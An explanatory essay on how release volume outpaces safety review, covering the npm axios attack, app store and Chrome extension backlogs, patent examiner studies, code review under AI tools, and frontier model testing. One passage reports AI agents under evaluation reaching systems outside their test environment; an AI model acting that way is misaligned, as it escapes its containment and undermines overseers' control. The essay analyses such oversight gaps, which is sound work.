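# When releases outpace safety review: software stores, npm and frontier AI models

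## What it means for releases to outpace review

npm is a public registry of ready-made JavaScript code. The software company GitHub runs it, and programmers download components from it to build into their own products. One of the most widely used components is axios, which sends and receives data over the web. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two harmful versions of axios, and anyone who installed either one also installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), writing for the monitoring company Datadog, puts the length of the attack at roughly three hours, from 00:21 to 03:25 UTC, when npm removed the versions. People download axios more than 100 million times a week. That averages about 600,000 downloads an hour, though only some of the downloads in those hours would have fetched the new versions.

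Three hours is a reasonable time for somebody to notice the problem, confirm it and take the versions down. But npm at the time released new versions before checking them for problems, so everyone who installed one of these versions in the meantime got it before any check had caught the problem.

Releases outpace review when items arrive faster than reviewers can examine them at the depth the review requires, and people use the items anyway. A release is the moment a product, an update or a model becomes usable by people or systems beyond those who made and tested it. A review is an examination to decide whether something is safe enough to release or to keep in use. Releases can outpace review even when the reviewers are careful, honest and good at their work.

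*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about patent offices, courts and academic journals, describes review overload with an inequality. Review works only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. The depth requirement matters because reviewers could otherwise clear any queue by checking each item less carefully. When V × L exceeds C, either some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it is more useful for stating the condition than for measuring it.

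When reviewers are overloaded, an unreviewed item puts people at risk only if someone uses it. The exposure window is the time from when a harmful item reaches users until somebody removes or disables it. Researchers cited in Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* put it at about 2 hours 53 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes for the two axios versions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a related term, "oversight saturation", for when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) act faster and in greater volume than their human overseers can follow. People who review releases face much the same overload, but they are trying to keep up with products on their way to users rather than actions inside a running system.

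### Four release channels

According to its *App Review* page, Apple reviews all apps and updates submitted to its app store, and on average finishes 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours. An app does not appear in the store until Apple has approved it, so the review is a gate, meaning a point that a release cannot pass without approval.

Browser extensions are small programs that add functions to a web browser, and many can read or change the pages their users visit. Google uses both people and software to review Chrome extensions before they enter the Chrome Web Store. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, review usually takes a few days and can take up to a few weeks. Reviewers look more closely at new developers, large code changes and extensions that ask for broad access to a user's browsing. Here too, release waits for review, except for one narrow class of updates.

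Publishing a package to a registry such as npm sends the code to a central server from which anyone can install it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that npm did not by default tie a project to one version of the packages it used. A new version could therefore enter other people's products without anyone choosing it. GitHub's *npm Registry* page makes users responsible for vetting the packages they install, while GitHub scans the registry for malicious code. For most of npm's history that scan did not delay releases, but it now does. GitHub announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (28 July 2026) that software would scan each new package before anyone could install it, typically in about five minutes, and then publish it, hold it for human review, or block it.

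Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds one also tests it and decides when to release it. In the United States, outside review depends on the developer's consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI, the AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June, the government asks developers for access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. A legal briefing on Mondaq notes that the order authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance, but that the consequences of refusing may be serious enough to make participation close to compulsory in practice.

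How close is hard to judge from outside. Officials settled the testing framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, though the text was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered. Developers may also show models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The Trump administration had asked them not to and then dropped the objection, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

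Security engineers call a rule default-deny if it blocks whatever nobody has expressly approved, and default-allow if it admits whatever nobody has expressly blocked. Apple's and Google's stores are default-deny at the point of publication, and npm was default-allow until July 2026. When reviewers fall behind under default-deny, the backlog of releases awaiting review grows and developers wait, whereas under default-allow nobody waits and users run releases that haven't been reviewed.

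npm's new arrangement is harder to place. Nothing becomes installable until the scan ends, which looks like default-deny. Yet the scan searches for signs of malice, and a package in which it finds none goes through without anyone having shown it to be safe. For frontier models the order of June 2026 leaves the formal position at default-allow, whatever pressure a developer may feel to cooperate.

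### Throughput and delay

Throughput is the number of items that reviewers finish in a week, and delay is the time one item takes from submission to decision. Neither can be inferred from the other alone. If a store receives 1,000 items a week and its reviewers finish 1,000 a week, but 3,000 are already waiting, each new item still waits three weeks because the reviewers have no spare time to reduce the backlog.

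npm before July 2026 came close to failing on delay alone. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* quotes a GitHub engineer, Zachary Steindler, who wrote in April that the company scanned every version of every package, that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code, and that a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. If so, the scanning software was keeping up with the volume, and what npm lacked was an answer before the first installation. The OpenSourceMalware post is less generous about the human part of the process. Its author, who tracks malicious packages for a living, writes that thousands of packages which credible researchers had reported were still sitting in the registry. That would be a shortage of throughput as well, at the stage where people confirm and remove.

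In a default-deny channel, where nothing is released until it is approved, a shortage of review capacity delays releases. In April 2026, Benz told extension developers on behalf of the Chrome Web Store team that a surge of new extensions had lengthened the wait for both new submissions and updates (*PSA*, 2026). Developers replied with reports of three- and four-week waits. Waits also varied widely. One developer had an extension approved within 30 minutes, while an urgent fix to another, submitted at around the same time, sat in the queue for days.

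Averages don't show that kind of spread. Apple's figure of 90% within 24 hours doesn't show how long the other 10% take. In July 2026, a developer complained on Apple's forum, in *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026), about a six-day wait for a routine update. One complaint is weak evidence about the store as a whole, but it shows why a developer with an urgent fix, or a user exposed to a flaw, should care more about the slowest cases than the typical one.

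Few companies can build frontier models, so V is small and rarely the problem. L is very large because a reviewer has to find out what a general-purpose system can do across many fields, and the developer may be training its successor in the meantime. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that laboratories publish how long each generation of model took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope the team had fixed in advance. They treat a widening gap between the two durations as a warning sign but do not call any particular ratio unsafe.

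Access does not remove the delay either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation reached systems outside their test environment. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, even though the company had built the system and had full access to it. A single incident cannot establish how long such recognition usually takes, but it suggests that the delay should be measured from the first signal to an adequate assessment, not just until someone notices the signal.

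### Failures that look similar

Releases outpaced review if more reviewer time before people began using the item would have prevented the harm. Otherwise, something else went wrong, and hiring reviewers or imposing a waiting period will probably not help much.

This failure is most often confused with the lag of law behind technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. The term is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a book that grew out of the Pacing Project at Arizona State University. In his chapter, Marchant argues that technology has sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. One of his examples is an air pollution statute in which the US Congress set requirements for meeting an ozone standard and obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to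 update the standard periodically, but made no allowance for the updates.

In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) trace the idea that regulation cannot keep up with technology to David Collingridge. He argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to steer only before people can foresee its effects, and that changing it has become expensive by the time those effects are clear. The technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) credits a 2009 book by Larry Downes with the "law of disruption", under which technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. However, a workshop slide apparently from 2004, AfNOG's *The Law of Disruption*, already attributes the law to Downes and a co-author, Mui. In *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, Aspray and Doty (2023) question whether regulation really cannot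 keep up.

The pacing problem concerns rules that fall behind, but a channel can have excellent rules and too few people to apply them. Google could have rewritten its extension policies every month and still had a review queue in April 2026. The timescales also differ, since a statute falls behind over years and the axios attack was over in about three hours. The two failures can occur together, and for frontier models they arguably do.

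Review can also fail because the reviewer lacks authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that independent evaluators of frontier models can look and warn but cannot halt anything. Six more months might help such an evaluator argue its warning better, but the developer could still ignore it. Authority also depends on time, because the power to stop a release is of little use if the evidence arrives after the release.

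A reviewer can also be captured, meaning that it depends on the organisation under review and biases its judgement in that organisation's favour. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft; two crashes killed 346 people. Capture can look like a shortage of time, because a company may rush an evaluation on purpose. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies with a commercial interest in launching tend to design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready, and shorten the search for failures under competitive pressure. If an independent team would have asked for more time and got it, the cause is the reviewer's lack of independence.

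Finally, even an honest reviewer with authority and unlimited time would miss some flaws before release. *The Watchtower Imperative* describes harms that build up over months of use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of skills that people hand over to it, as "undetectable in principle" by fixed tests before release. The phrase may be too strong, because a long trial with volunteers could detect some of these effects. But such a trial amounts to watching people use the product, and the remedy for these harms is observation after release and the ability to withdraw the product.

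### Where the edges are

Chrome's extension reviewers fell behind in April 2026, but the backlog did not push unreviewed code out to users. Instead, users were left with old code that no longer worked. The maker of an extension with 600,000 users wrote that a browser change had broken it, and that a fix was ready almost at once but spent seven days in review. Under the definition, review was overloaded but releases did not outpace it. The distinction matters because faster review would help developers but might let harmful code reach users. Slow review can also make users less safe, because if the waiting update fixes a security flaw, they are exposed to that flaw for longer.

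A queue like that also creates pressure to relax the review. Developers in the thread asked for paid expedited review and for priority over newcomers. Google eventually responded by changing the order in which reviewers take items and limiting how many extensions each publisher may have, with a default of two, as Bay (2026) announced on 20 August in *Chrome Web Store updates*. Bay reports, without giving figures, that review times are back to expected levels. A cap on submissions lowers V without changing L, so in principle it protects the depth of each review, whereas a demand for faster decisions does not.

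A fast review can still be adequate. Google's *Skip review for eligible changes* describes updates that skip the normal review and go live within a few minutes. They qualify only if the developer has changed nothing except certain lists of filtering rules, and only if every rule added or altered belongs to a class that Google has defined as safe. Software can check these conditions, so the review doesn't need to be deep and a few minutes are enough. Naito excludes such cases from the overload argument because volume is not a problem when a mechanical check can establish that an item is correct. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a review of a frontier model can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent". npm's five-minute scan should likewise be judged by what it catches rather than how fast it runs.

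A product that changes after its review is the hardest to classify. Axios had been a trusted component for years, but that did not protect users on 31 March, because the harmful items were new versions. Approval applies to the version that reviewers saw. If the channel treats each new version as a new item and users receive it before anyone has examined it properly, releases have outpaced review in the ordinary sense. Even an unchanged version may need another review when circumstances change. Google periodically re-examines published extensions because attackers' methods and its own policies change. Releases have also outpaced review if a second review is required and reviewers never do it, but not if the channel never required one. In that case, more reviewers would not have helped.

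Review of frontier models can fall behind even when the first review was thorough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes capability evaluations as "point-in-time evidence" about a model's behaviour, which is insufficient unless the developer can also vouch for the processes and organisation around the model. A developer may also use a model for its own work before any public release, which is known as internal deployment. A review timed for the public launch then examines a system already in use.

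## What gives way when reviewers are overloaded

Naito's condition fails when items need more reviewer time (V × L) than is available (C). The backlog then grows, reviewers spend less time on each item, or some items go out unreviewed. More than one of these can happen at once.

Under default-deny, overload mostly causes delays, as it did for developers waiting on Google and Apple in 2026, while under default-allow it mostly leads to unreviewed releases. Reviewers can also rush in either kind of channel, which is the hardest problem for outsiders to detect because a rushed review results in the same approval as a careful one.

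### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a desk can review 125 items a day and receives 100. Then arrivals rise by 84%, to 184 a day. The desk still finishes 125, so the backlog grows by 59 a day and reaches 1,770 items after 30 days. A new item waits behind all of them, which takes about 14 days at 125 a day. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of items finished per day.

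The delay also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fell back to 100 a day on day 31, the desk would have only 25 spare reviews a day for the backlog and would need 71 days to clear it.

Waits start to lengthen well before arrivals reach capacity. The simplest queueing formula treats the desk as a single reviewer who takes items in order, with arrivals and review times that vary at random. The average time from submission to decision is then 1 / (capacity − arrivals), in working days. With a capacity of 125 items a day, the average is about 19 minutes of an eight-hour shift at 100 arrivals a day, 96 minutes at 120, and a whole working day at 124. A 24% rise in arrivals, from 100 to 124, therefore makes the average time 25 times as long. Above 125, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing.

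Waits rise steeply because items arrive in clumps. Reviewers can't use a quiet hour to examine items that haven't been submitted yet, so the spare time is lost. The queue that builds up in a busy hour shrinks only in quiet ones, and there are fewer of those as arrivals approach capacity. Real desks have several reviewers and more regular days, so the exact figures will differ, but waits rise in the same steep way. Idle time keeps waits short, even though a manager who sees reviewers idle for a fifth of the day might conclude that the desk is overstaffed.

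If the desk cannot let items wait, it has to handle 184 items in the time planned for 125. Either each item gets about two-thirds of the intended review time, or about a third of the items are released without review.

Naito points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch, so rushed review is hard to notice even from inside. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of items are harmful, and that reviewers catch 90% of those when they have enough time and 70% when they are hurried. At 100 items a day, with enough time, they catch 1.8 harmful items and miss 0.2. At 184 a day, hurried, they catch about 2.6 and miss about 1.1. Misses rise more than fivefold, while the institution's records show reviewers catching more harmful items than before.

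### Why faster development makes review a target

When development speeds up and review does not, review can become the slowest step. A company might spend eight weeks developing a product and two weeks reviewing it. If new tools cut development to one week, the whole process shrinks from ten weeks to three, and review grows from a fifth of the total to two-thirds. Speeding up development further cannot bring the total below two weeks.

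Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who published the reasoning in a 1967 paper on computer processors. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Here f is 0.8 and s is 8, so the whole job becomes about 3.3 times faster.

Halving the review would have saved one week in ten in the old process, but it saves one week in three in the new one. Review is as useful as ever, but skimping on it now speeds up the process far more. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI development in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Each further step of automation speeds up the whole process more than the last, so leaving a step to people becomes a growing disadvantage, especially when companies are racing one another. They argue that reviewers who cannot keep up with AI agents end up either rubber-stamping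 the agents' work or passing the review to other agents.

The AI company Anthropic already shows some sign of this pressure. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. It also reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

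Amdahl's law describes a single job whose steps run one after another. The problem is worse when separate teams handle development and review. In the example, developers can now finish a product every week, but reviewers need two weeks for each. V × L is then twice C, and the backlog grows by one product every two weeks. The company could shorten the total time by starting review during development, but reviewers would then be examining something that may change before release.

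### What less time does to decisions

Some of the best evidence on hurried reviewers comes from patents. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office compares each application with earlier patents and publications to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. Applicants may wait several years for a decision, but the examiner spends an average of only nineteen hours on the application, so a long wait doesn't mean a thorough review.

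In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) made use of the fact that patent examiners get 10 to 15% less time per application with each promotion to a higher pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest. For compound tools, one of the simplest, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2.

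The study covered about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so lasting differences in leniency between examiners could not explain the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so it is unlikely that promoted examiners were receiving better inventions.

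As their hours roughly halved, patent examiners became 10 to 19 percentage points more likely to grant a patent. The lower figure accounts for their years of experience. The office granted 68% of applications overall. Examiners also seem to have searched less. In the patents they issued, the share of prior art found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Their refusals were less often based on obviousness, which takes the longest to establish because examiners usually have to combine several earlier documents.

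To test whether granting more patents meant granting worse ones, Frakes and Wasserman examined about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents issued by examiners at the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted by both foreign offices than patents issued by examiners at the lowest grade, a relative drop of about 16%. Foreign decisions are a rough measure of patent quality, but if the extra patents were sound, it is hard to see why foreign approval would fall as American examiners were promoted.

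Grant rates rose even at earlier promotions, where formal supervision stayed the same. Lighter supervision at the top grades may have let examiners slack, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Rates also tended to drift down while an examiner remained at one grade, as if examiners were learning to work within the new time allowance. Slacking would not obviously explain that pattern, or why the most time-consuming kind of refusal fell most.

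The errors leaned towards approval because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. An unfinished search therefore ends in a grant. Release channels that work this way are called default-allow. Where reviewers have to justify approval instead, hurried decisions would probably lean towards refusing good items.

Giving examiners more time might pay for itself. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, the same two researchers later estimated that the extra effort would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation.

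The evidence from software is thinner. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system. Reviews that took longer to complete were more likely to catch the flaw, and reviewers were more likely to miss it when a change spread over more directories. They tended to spot flaws visible in a few lines and to miss those that required running the code or understanding a larger part of it. This is what one would expect of shallow review, although a review can take a long time to complete without the reviewer spending much of that time reading.

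More puzzlingly, Paul and colleagues found that developers who had done more reviews missed more problems. They counted all the reviews a developer had ever done, so the result may reflect either fatigue or experienced developers getting the hardest code.

Reading speed appears to matter too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a guideline from earlier research that reviewers should not exceed 200 lines an hour. In the avionics projects described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), reviews at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of defects, while inspections at a little over 200 found 68%. However, programmers did the fast reviews on their own code, while colleagues did the slower inspections, so the difference can't be attributed to speed alone.

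*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of overload, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their output, measured as code changes merged per engineer. The company reached that target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, software was reviewing more changes than people were, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. But the rate at which developers reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat.

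The flat figures for reversals and fixes are good evidence that obvious breakage did not suddenly rise. They are rather weak evidence about subtler problems, because they include only mistakes that somebody has noticed, and some security flaws go unnoticed for years. If quality did hold steady, the earlier reviews may have been more thorough than necessary, or automated reviewers may have made up the difference.

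### Ways to restore the balance

To bring V × L back under C, an institution can add reviewers, admit fewer items, reduce the time each item needs, or review only a selection.

Hiring may be enough if arrivals jump once and then level off. The invented desk would need 47% more capacity to match 184 items a day, and more than that to keep waits short. If arrivals keep growing by a steady percentage, hiring mostly delays overload. Naito calculates that when load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. These comparisons assume that load keeps compounding and capacity does not, which is a guess for any particular channel.

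Some institutions limit who may submit. The essay *the final bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed changes from people its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the maintainers' time, but it also turns away good work from strangers.

Spending less time on each item helps only if the item needs less review. Fees can reduce how much review an item needs. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a statement of what the patent covers) beyond the fifteenth, and Naito cites research showing that applicants filed fewer claims after the office introduced such fees in 2008. But applicants adapt, and because they pay effectively nothing extra for a longer description, descriptions have been growing longer for two decades.

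AI may be raising both L and V. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed software developers, and 49% of respondents to one question said that since AI-assisted coding arrived, they more often met changes whose author could not explain or justify them. The reviewer then has to work out what the author would once have explained.

When reviewers check only some items, the rest are released unexamined. Choosing the items that look riskiest works well only if harmful items look different from ordinary ones. A small random sample also lets most harmful items through, but it lets reviewers estimate how many they are missing, which their ordinary records don't show.

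These measures can also work together. A Hamilton Project policy proposal by Frakes and Wasserman would limit repeat applications for the same invention, give patent examiners more time, and change the fees so that a patent office short of money has less reason to grant patents.

### A cap on submissions at STOC

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried to limit submissions to its 2027 meeting by allowing each author at most five papers. It had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, but the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the expected increase to AI tools, which let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to two neighbouring conferences had just risen by 50% and 66%, and those to ICLR, a large machine-learning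 conference, had tripled to 60,000.

The public list of submissions to STOC shows 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number. The cap on papers per author may still have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have come without it. But it did not limit the total, because the number of authors could grow, and it did not affect the many people who would have sent only one or two papers anyway. A cap on the total would certainly have limited the load, but the committee would then have needed a way to choose which papers to read.

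STOC also made each submission more work for its authors, who must record a video explaining the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, a listed author must present it in person, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. Naito recommends this kind of requirement for submissions beyond a set allowance, because it takes up a real person's time for every paper. The requirement evidently did not deter enough people to keep the number of submissions near 800.

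The committee has 99 members and 1,665 papers, or about 17 papers per member even if only one person reads each paper, though outside reviewers share the work. Submissions closed on 2 November 2026, and authors are due to hear on 1 February 2027. The fixed date prevents a backlog from building up, as the deadlines for drug reviews are meant to, so a heavy workload puts pressure on the depth of review instead.

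STOC's rules give a hurried reviewer several quick grounds for rejecting a paper. STOC guarantees only that the abstract, the table of contents and the first twelve pages will be read, and the committee may reject a paper for poor exposition without a full review. Reviewers may also reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, "with no consideration of the technical merits". A hurried patent examiner, by contrast, has to grant whatever they cannot find a reason to refuse. STOC is therefore more likely to err by rejecting a good paper, which is hard on its authors but leaves them free to submit it elsewhere.

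## How app stores check apps before publication

Apple's reviewers receive new submissions every day of the year, so their backlog can keep growing, whereas STOC's committee can close submissions before it starts reading. Apple's App Store is also the clearest example of review controlling release, because in most countries iPhone owners have no other ordinary way to install an app.

### From submission to decision

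To publish an app on Apple's App Store, a developer uploads a finished version with the description and images for its store page. The app is marked "Waiting for Review" until a reviewer picks it up, and then "In Review". Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, writes that Apple gives no estimate of the wait, which may be hours or days. After a rejection, the developer can reply, fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal, and then waits again. Updates go through the same process, however small the change and however long the developer has been in the store. Developers can ask Apple to expedite a review.

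Apple groups its rules under safety, performance, business, design and legal requirements. One performance rule, guideline 2.5.2, bars apps from downloading or running code that changes their features, so that users get the app that reviewers approved. In March 2026 Apple used this rule to block updates to several apps that generate new software on request, and removed one of the apps, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple's App Store, and Apple is fighting back*.

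### What reviewers reject and what Apple removes later

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* covers the last full year. The 2024 figures come from 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024* and AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 7,771,599 | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 1,931,400 | 2,093,244 |
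| Share rejected | 24.9% | 23.0% |
| Apps removed from the store | 82,509 | 166,899 |

Most rejections have little to do with danger. In 2025, Apple cited its performance rules, which cover things like crashes and unfinished features, in about 1.35 million rejections, and its safety rules in about 151,000, or 7% of the total. The safety figure understates how much the reviews protect users, because guideline 2.5.2 counts as a performance rule and one rejection can cite several sections. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions it had first rejected.

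Removals are better evidence of what reviewers miss. In 2025, Apple removed 90,608 previously approved apps for fraud and another 72,271 because they were outdated. Some of the apps removed for fraud may have entered the store years earlier, so the fraud figure isn't an error rate. Apple also closed 192,702 developer accounts for fraud, so some apps may have been removed because of their developer's conduct rather than anything a reviewer could have seen.

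The report doesn't give the length of time users were exposed to the fraudulent apps. A bad approval could spread quickly because phones install updates automatically by default. Apple counts about 46.6 billion automatic updates in an average week.

### The surge in AI-written apps

The number of new apps launched each year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to The Information's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026), which uses data from the research firm Sensor Tower. In 2025 it grew by 30%, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, developers published 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier. The Information thinks the likely cause is vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and an AI tool writes it. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* reports a smaller rise of 60% for the same quarter, based on data from another firm, Appfigures.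 Neither figure measures how many of the new apps AI wrote.

Sensor Tower's 84% is the rise in new apps that reached the store. Some outlets, including AppleInsider, reported it as a rise in submissions, which also include updates and anything Apple rejects. The 235,800 new apps average about 18,000 a week, and Apple was then processing more than 200,000 submissions a week.

MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that Apple rejected over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Apple also published nearly 600,000 new apps, so new apps accounted for roughly 1.8 million submissions, a fifth of the total. If new-app submissions had grown by 84% and updates had not grown, total submissions would have risen by roughly 17%.

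Based on the same figures, Apple appears to have rejected about two in three new-app submissions but only one in nine updates. These rates are approximate because they combine Apple's counts with Sensor Tower's. Still, a surge in new apps gives reviewers more of the submissions they are most likely to reject.

Total submissions eventually rose much further. They averaged 175,000 a week in 2025. *App Store review times are being dragged down* (Mobilegamer.biz, 20 October 2026) gives Apple's figure for the previous 12 weeks as 378,000 a week. New-app submissions would have had to grow nearly sevenfold to explain that increase alone, so developers are probably sending many more updates too.

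### How a short average fits with waits of weeks

According to The Next Web, developers in March 2026 reported waits of 7 to 30 days or more, and most of that time passed before a reviewer picked up the submission. One man who builds apps with AI had been waiting about six weeks for his app to go live, according to a Business Insider report excerpted in Briefly's *Developers warn flood of vibe-coded apps could slow Apple approvals*.

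Apple denied in April that review times were getting longer. According to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*, Apple told The Information that it had processed more than 200,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, with an average review time of 1.5 days and 90% finished within 48 hours. Apple conceded to Business Insider that some waits had been longer.

These accounts can all be true, since thousands of developers a week could have good reason to complain even if Apple's figures are correct. At 200,000 submissions a week, the 10% that miss the 48-hour mark amount to 20,000. If the other 90% took one day on average, the slow 10% would have to average six days for the overall average to be 1.5 days (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5). If the faster group averaged half a day, the slow group would have to average ten and a half days.

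The long waits also seem to affect particular kinds of submission. If new apps are still a fifth of all submissions, and every slow submission were a new app, half of new apps would miss the 48-hour mark. In the Apple forum thread *First iOS release stuck in “Waiting for Review” since July 21, 2026* (2026), a developer described a first game that had waited nearly 12 days without entering review. Another user replied that first submissions were taking much longer than updates.

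Reviews of Mac apps are slow too. *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing* (Tsai, 2026) collects developers' complaints from March to October, many about Mac reviews that took five days or more. One developer's iPhone app passed review in two minutes, while the Mac version spent days in review. Tsai points out that Mac apps are a small share of submissions, so their waits could triple and the overall average would still look short.

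Apple and developers may also be measuring different things. If Apple rejects an app twice and then approves it, the developer counts the days from first upload to publication, while Apple counts three separate submissions. An average of completed reviews also leaves out submissions still in the queue.

Even so, Apple's April reply suggests some slowdown, because it gave 48 hours for 90% of reviews, while Apple's App Review page gives 24. A reader of Tsai's blog also quotes a commitment Apple proposed to Britain's competition regulator to aim for 24 hours from 1 April. Apple could have met the 24-hour target and still quoted 48 hours, but it is hard to see why it would.

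### What gave way

In October Apple again reported that reviews took an average of 1.5 days, and 14 hours for minor updates, although it was now handling nearly twice as many submissions as in the spring. Developers described longer waits. Marco Arment, a longtime iPhone app developer, wrote in August that most reviews were taking six days or more, after a decade of taking one to three, and that the change had come suddenly about a month earlier.

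A change in the mix of submissions could hide a slowdown like that. Suppose minor updates take 14 hours and make up 40% of submissions, and other submissions average 2.1 days. The overall average is then 1.5 days. If minor updates grow to 60%, other submissions can slow to 2.9 days without changing the overall average.

Apple also told Mobilegamer.biz that it had given priority to updates of existing apps. This doesn't add reviewer time, so it mostly shifts the wait onto new apps. That fits what studios reported. One with a five-year-old game had noticed no change in its update reviews, while others were waiting weeks for approvals. Prioritizing updates is sensible for safety, since an update may fix a flaw in an app that people already use.

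It is harder to tell whether reviews became shallower. To double its output, Apple needed about twice the reviewer time or had to spend about half as much on each submission. In its October reply, Apple mentioned more automation, stronger abuse detection and safeguards against developers resubmitting apps with unresolved problems, but no new reviewers. In April a spokesperson had said a person must review every submission, with growing help from AI tools. If that rule still holds and Apple has not hired heavily, each person is probably spending less time on each app. The software may make up for that, but Apple gave no figures for what the software catches.

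Some developers think the quality of review has dropped. One studio head told Mobilegamer.biz about rejections that looked automated and rested on wrong conclusions, and said reviewers had overlooked test accounts and notes. In November, Apple rejected an update to the app Plinky over subscriptions that its developer said had been there unchanged for more than two years. Tsai (2026) quotes the complaint in *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*. These are individual grievances, and developers complained about App Review long before 2026. But mistaken rejections are the error to expect from hurried reviewers, and they lengthen the queue because developers usually resubmit the app.

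Apple has also tried to reduce the number of weak submissions. In June it tightened its rules against apps that "do not add value" (Mendes, 2026, *Apple tightens App Store rules against apps that ‘do not add value’*). The changes target crowded categories such as flashlights, wallpapers and simple timers, and let Apple remove apps that attract no users or that nobody maintains, according to MacTechNews' *App Store*. Such rules save reviewers time only if they discourage submissions, since a person or an automated system still has to examine and reject the weak apps that arrive.

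### What the gate prevents and what it costs

Apple kept unreviewed apps out of its store even when submissions doubled, but approval doesn't guarantee that an app is safe. Mendes (2026) reports in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* that in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of apps in the store that use AI to make fake nude images of people. Apple tightened its rules in October. In April it removed Freecash, a rewards app, for breaking its rules, but only after the app had climbed the store's top charts. TechCrunch suggests in *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why* that the surge in new apps may be causing such mistakes.

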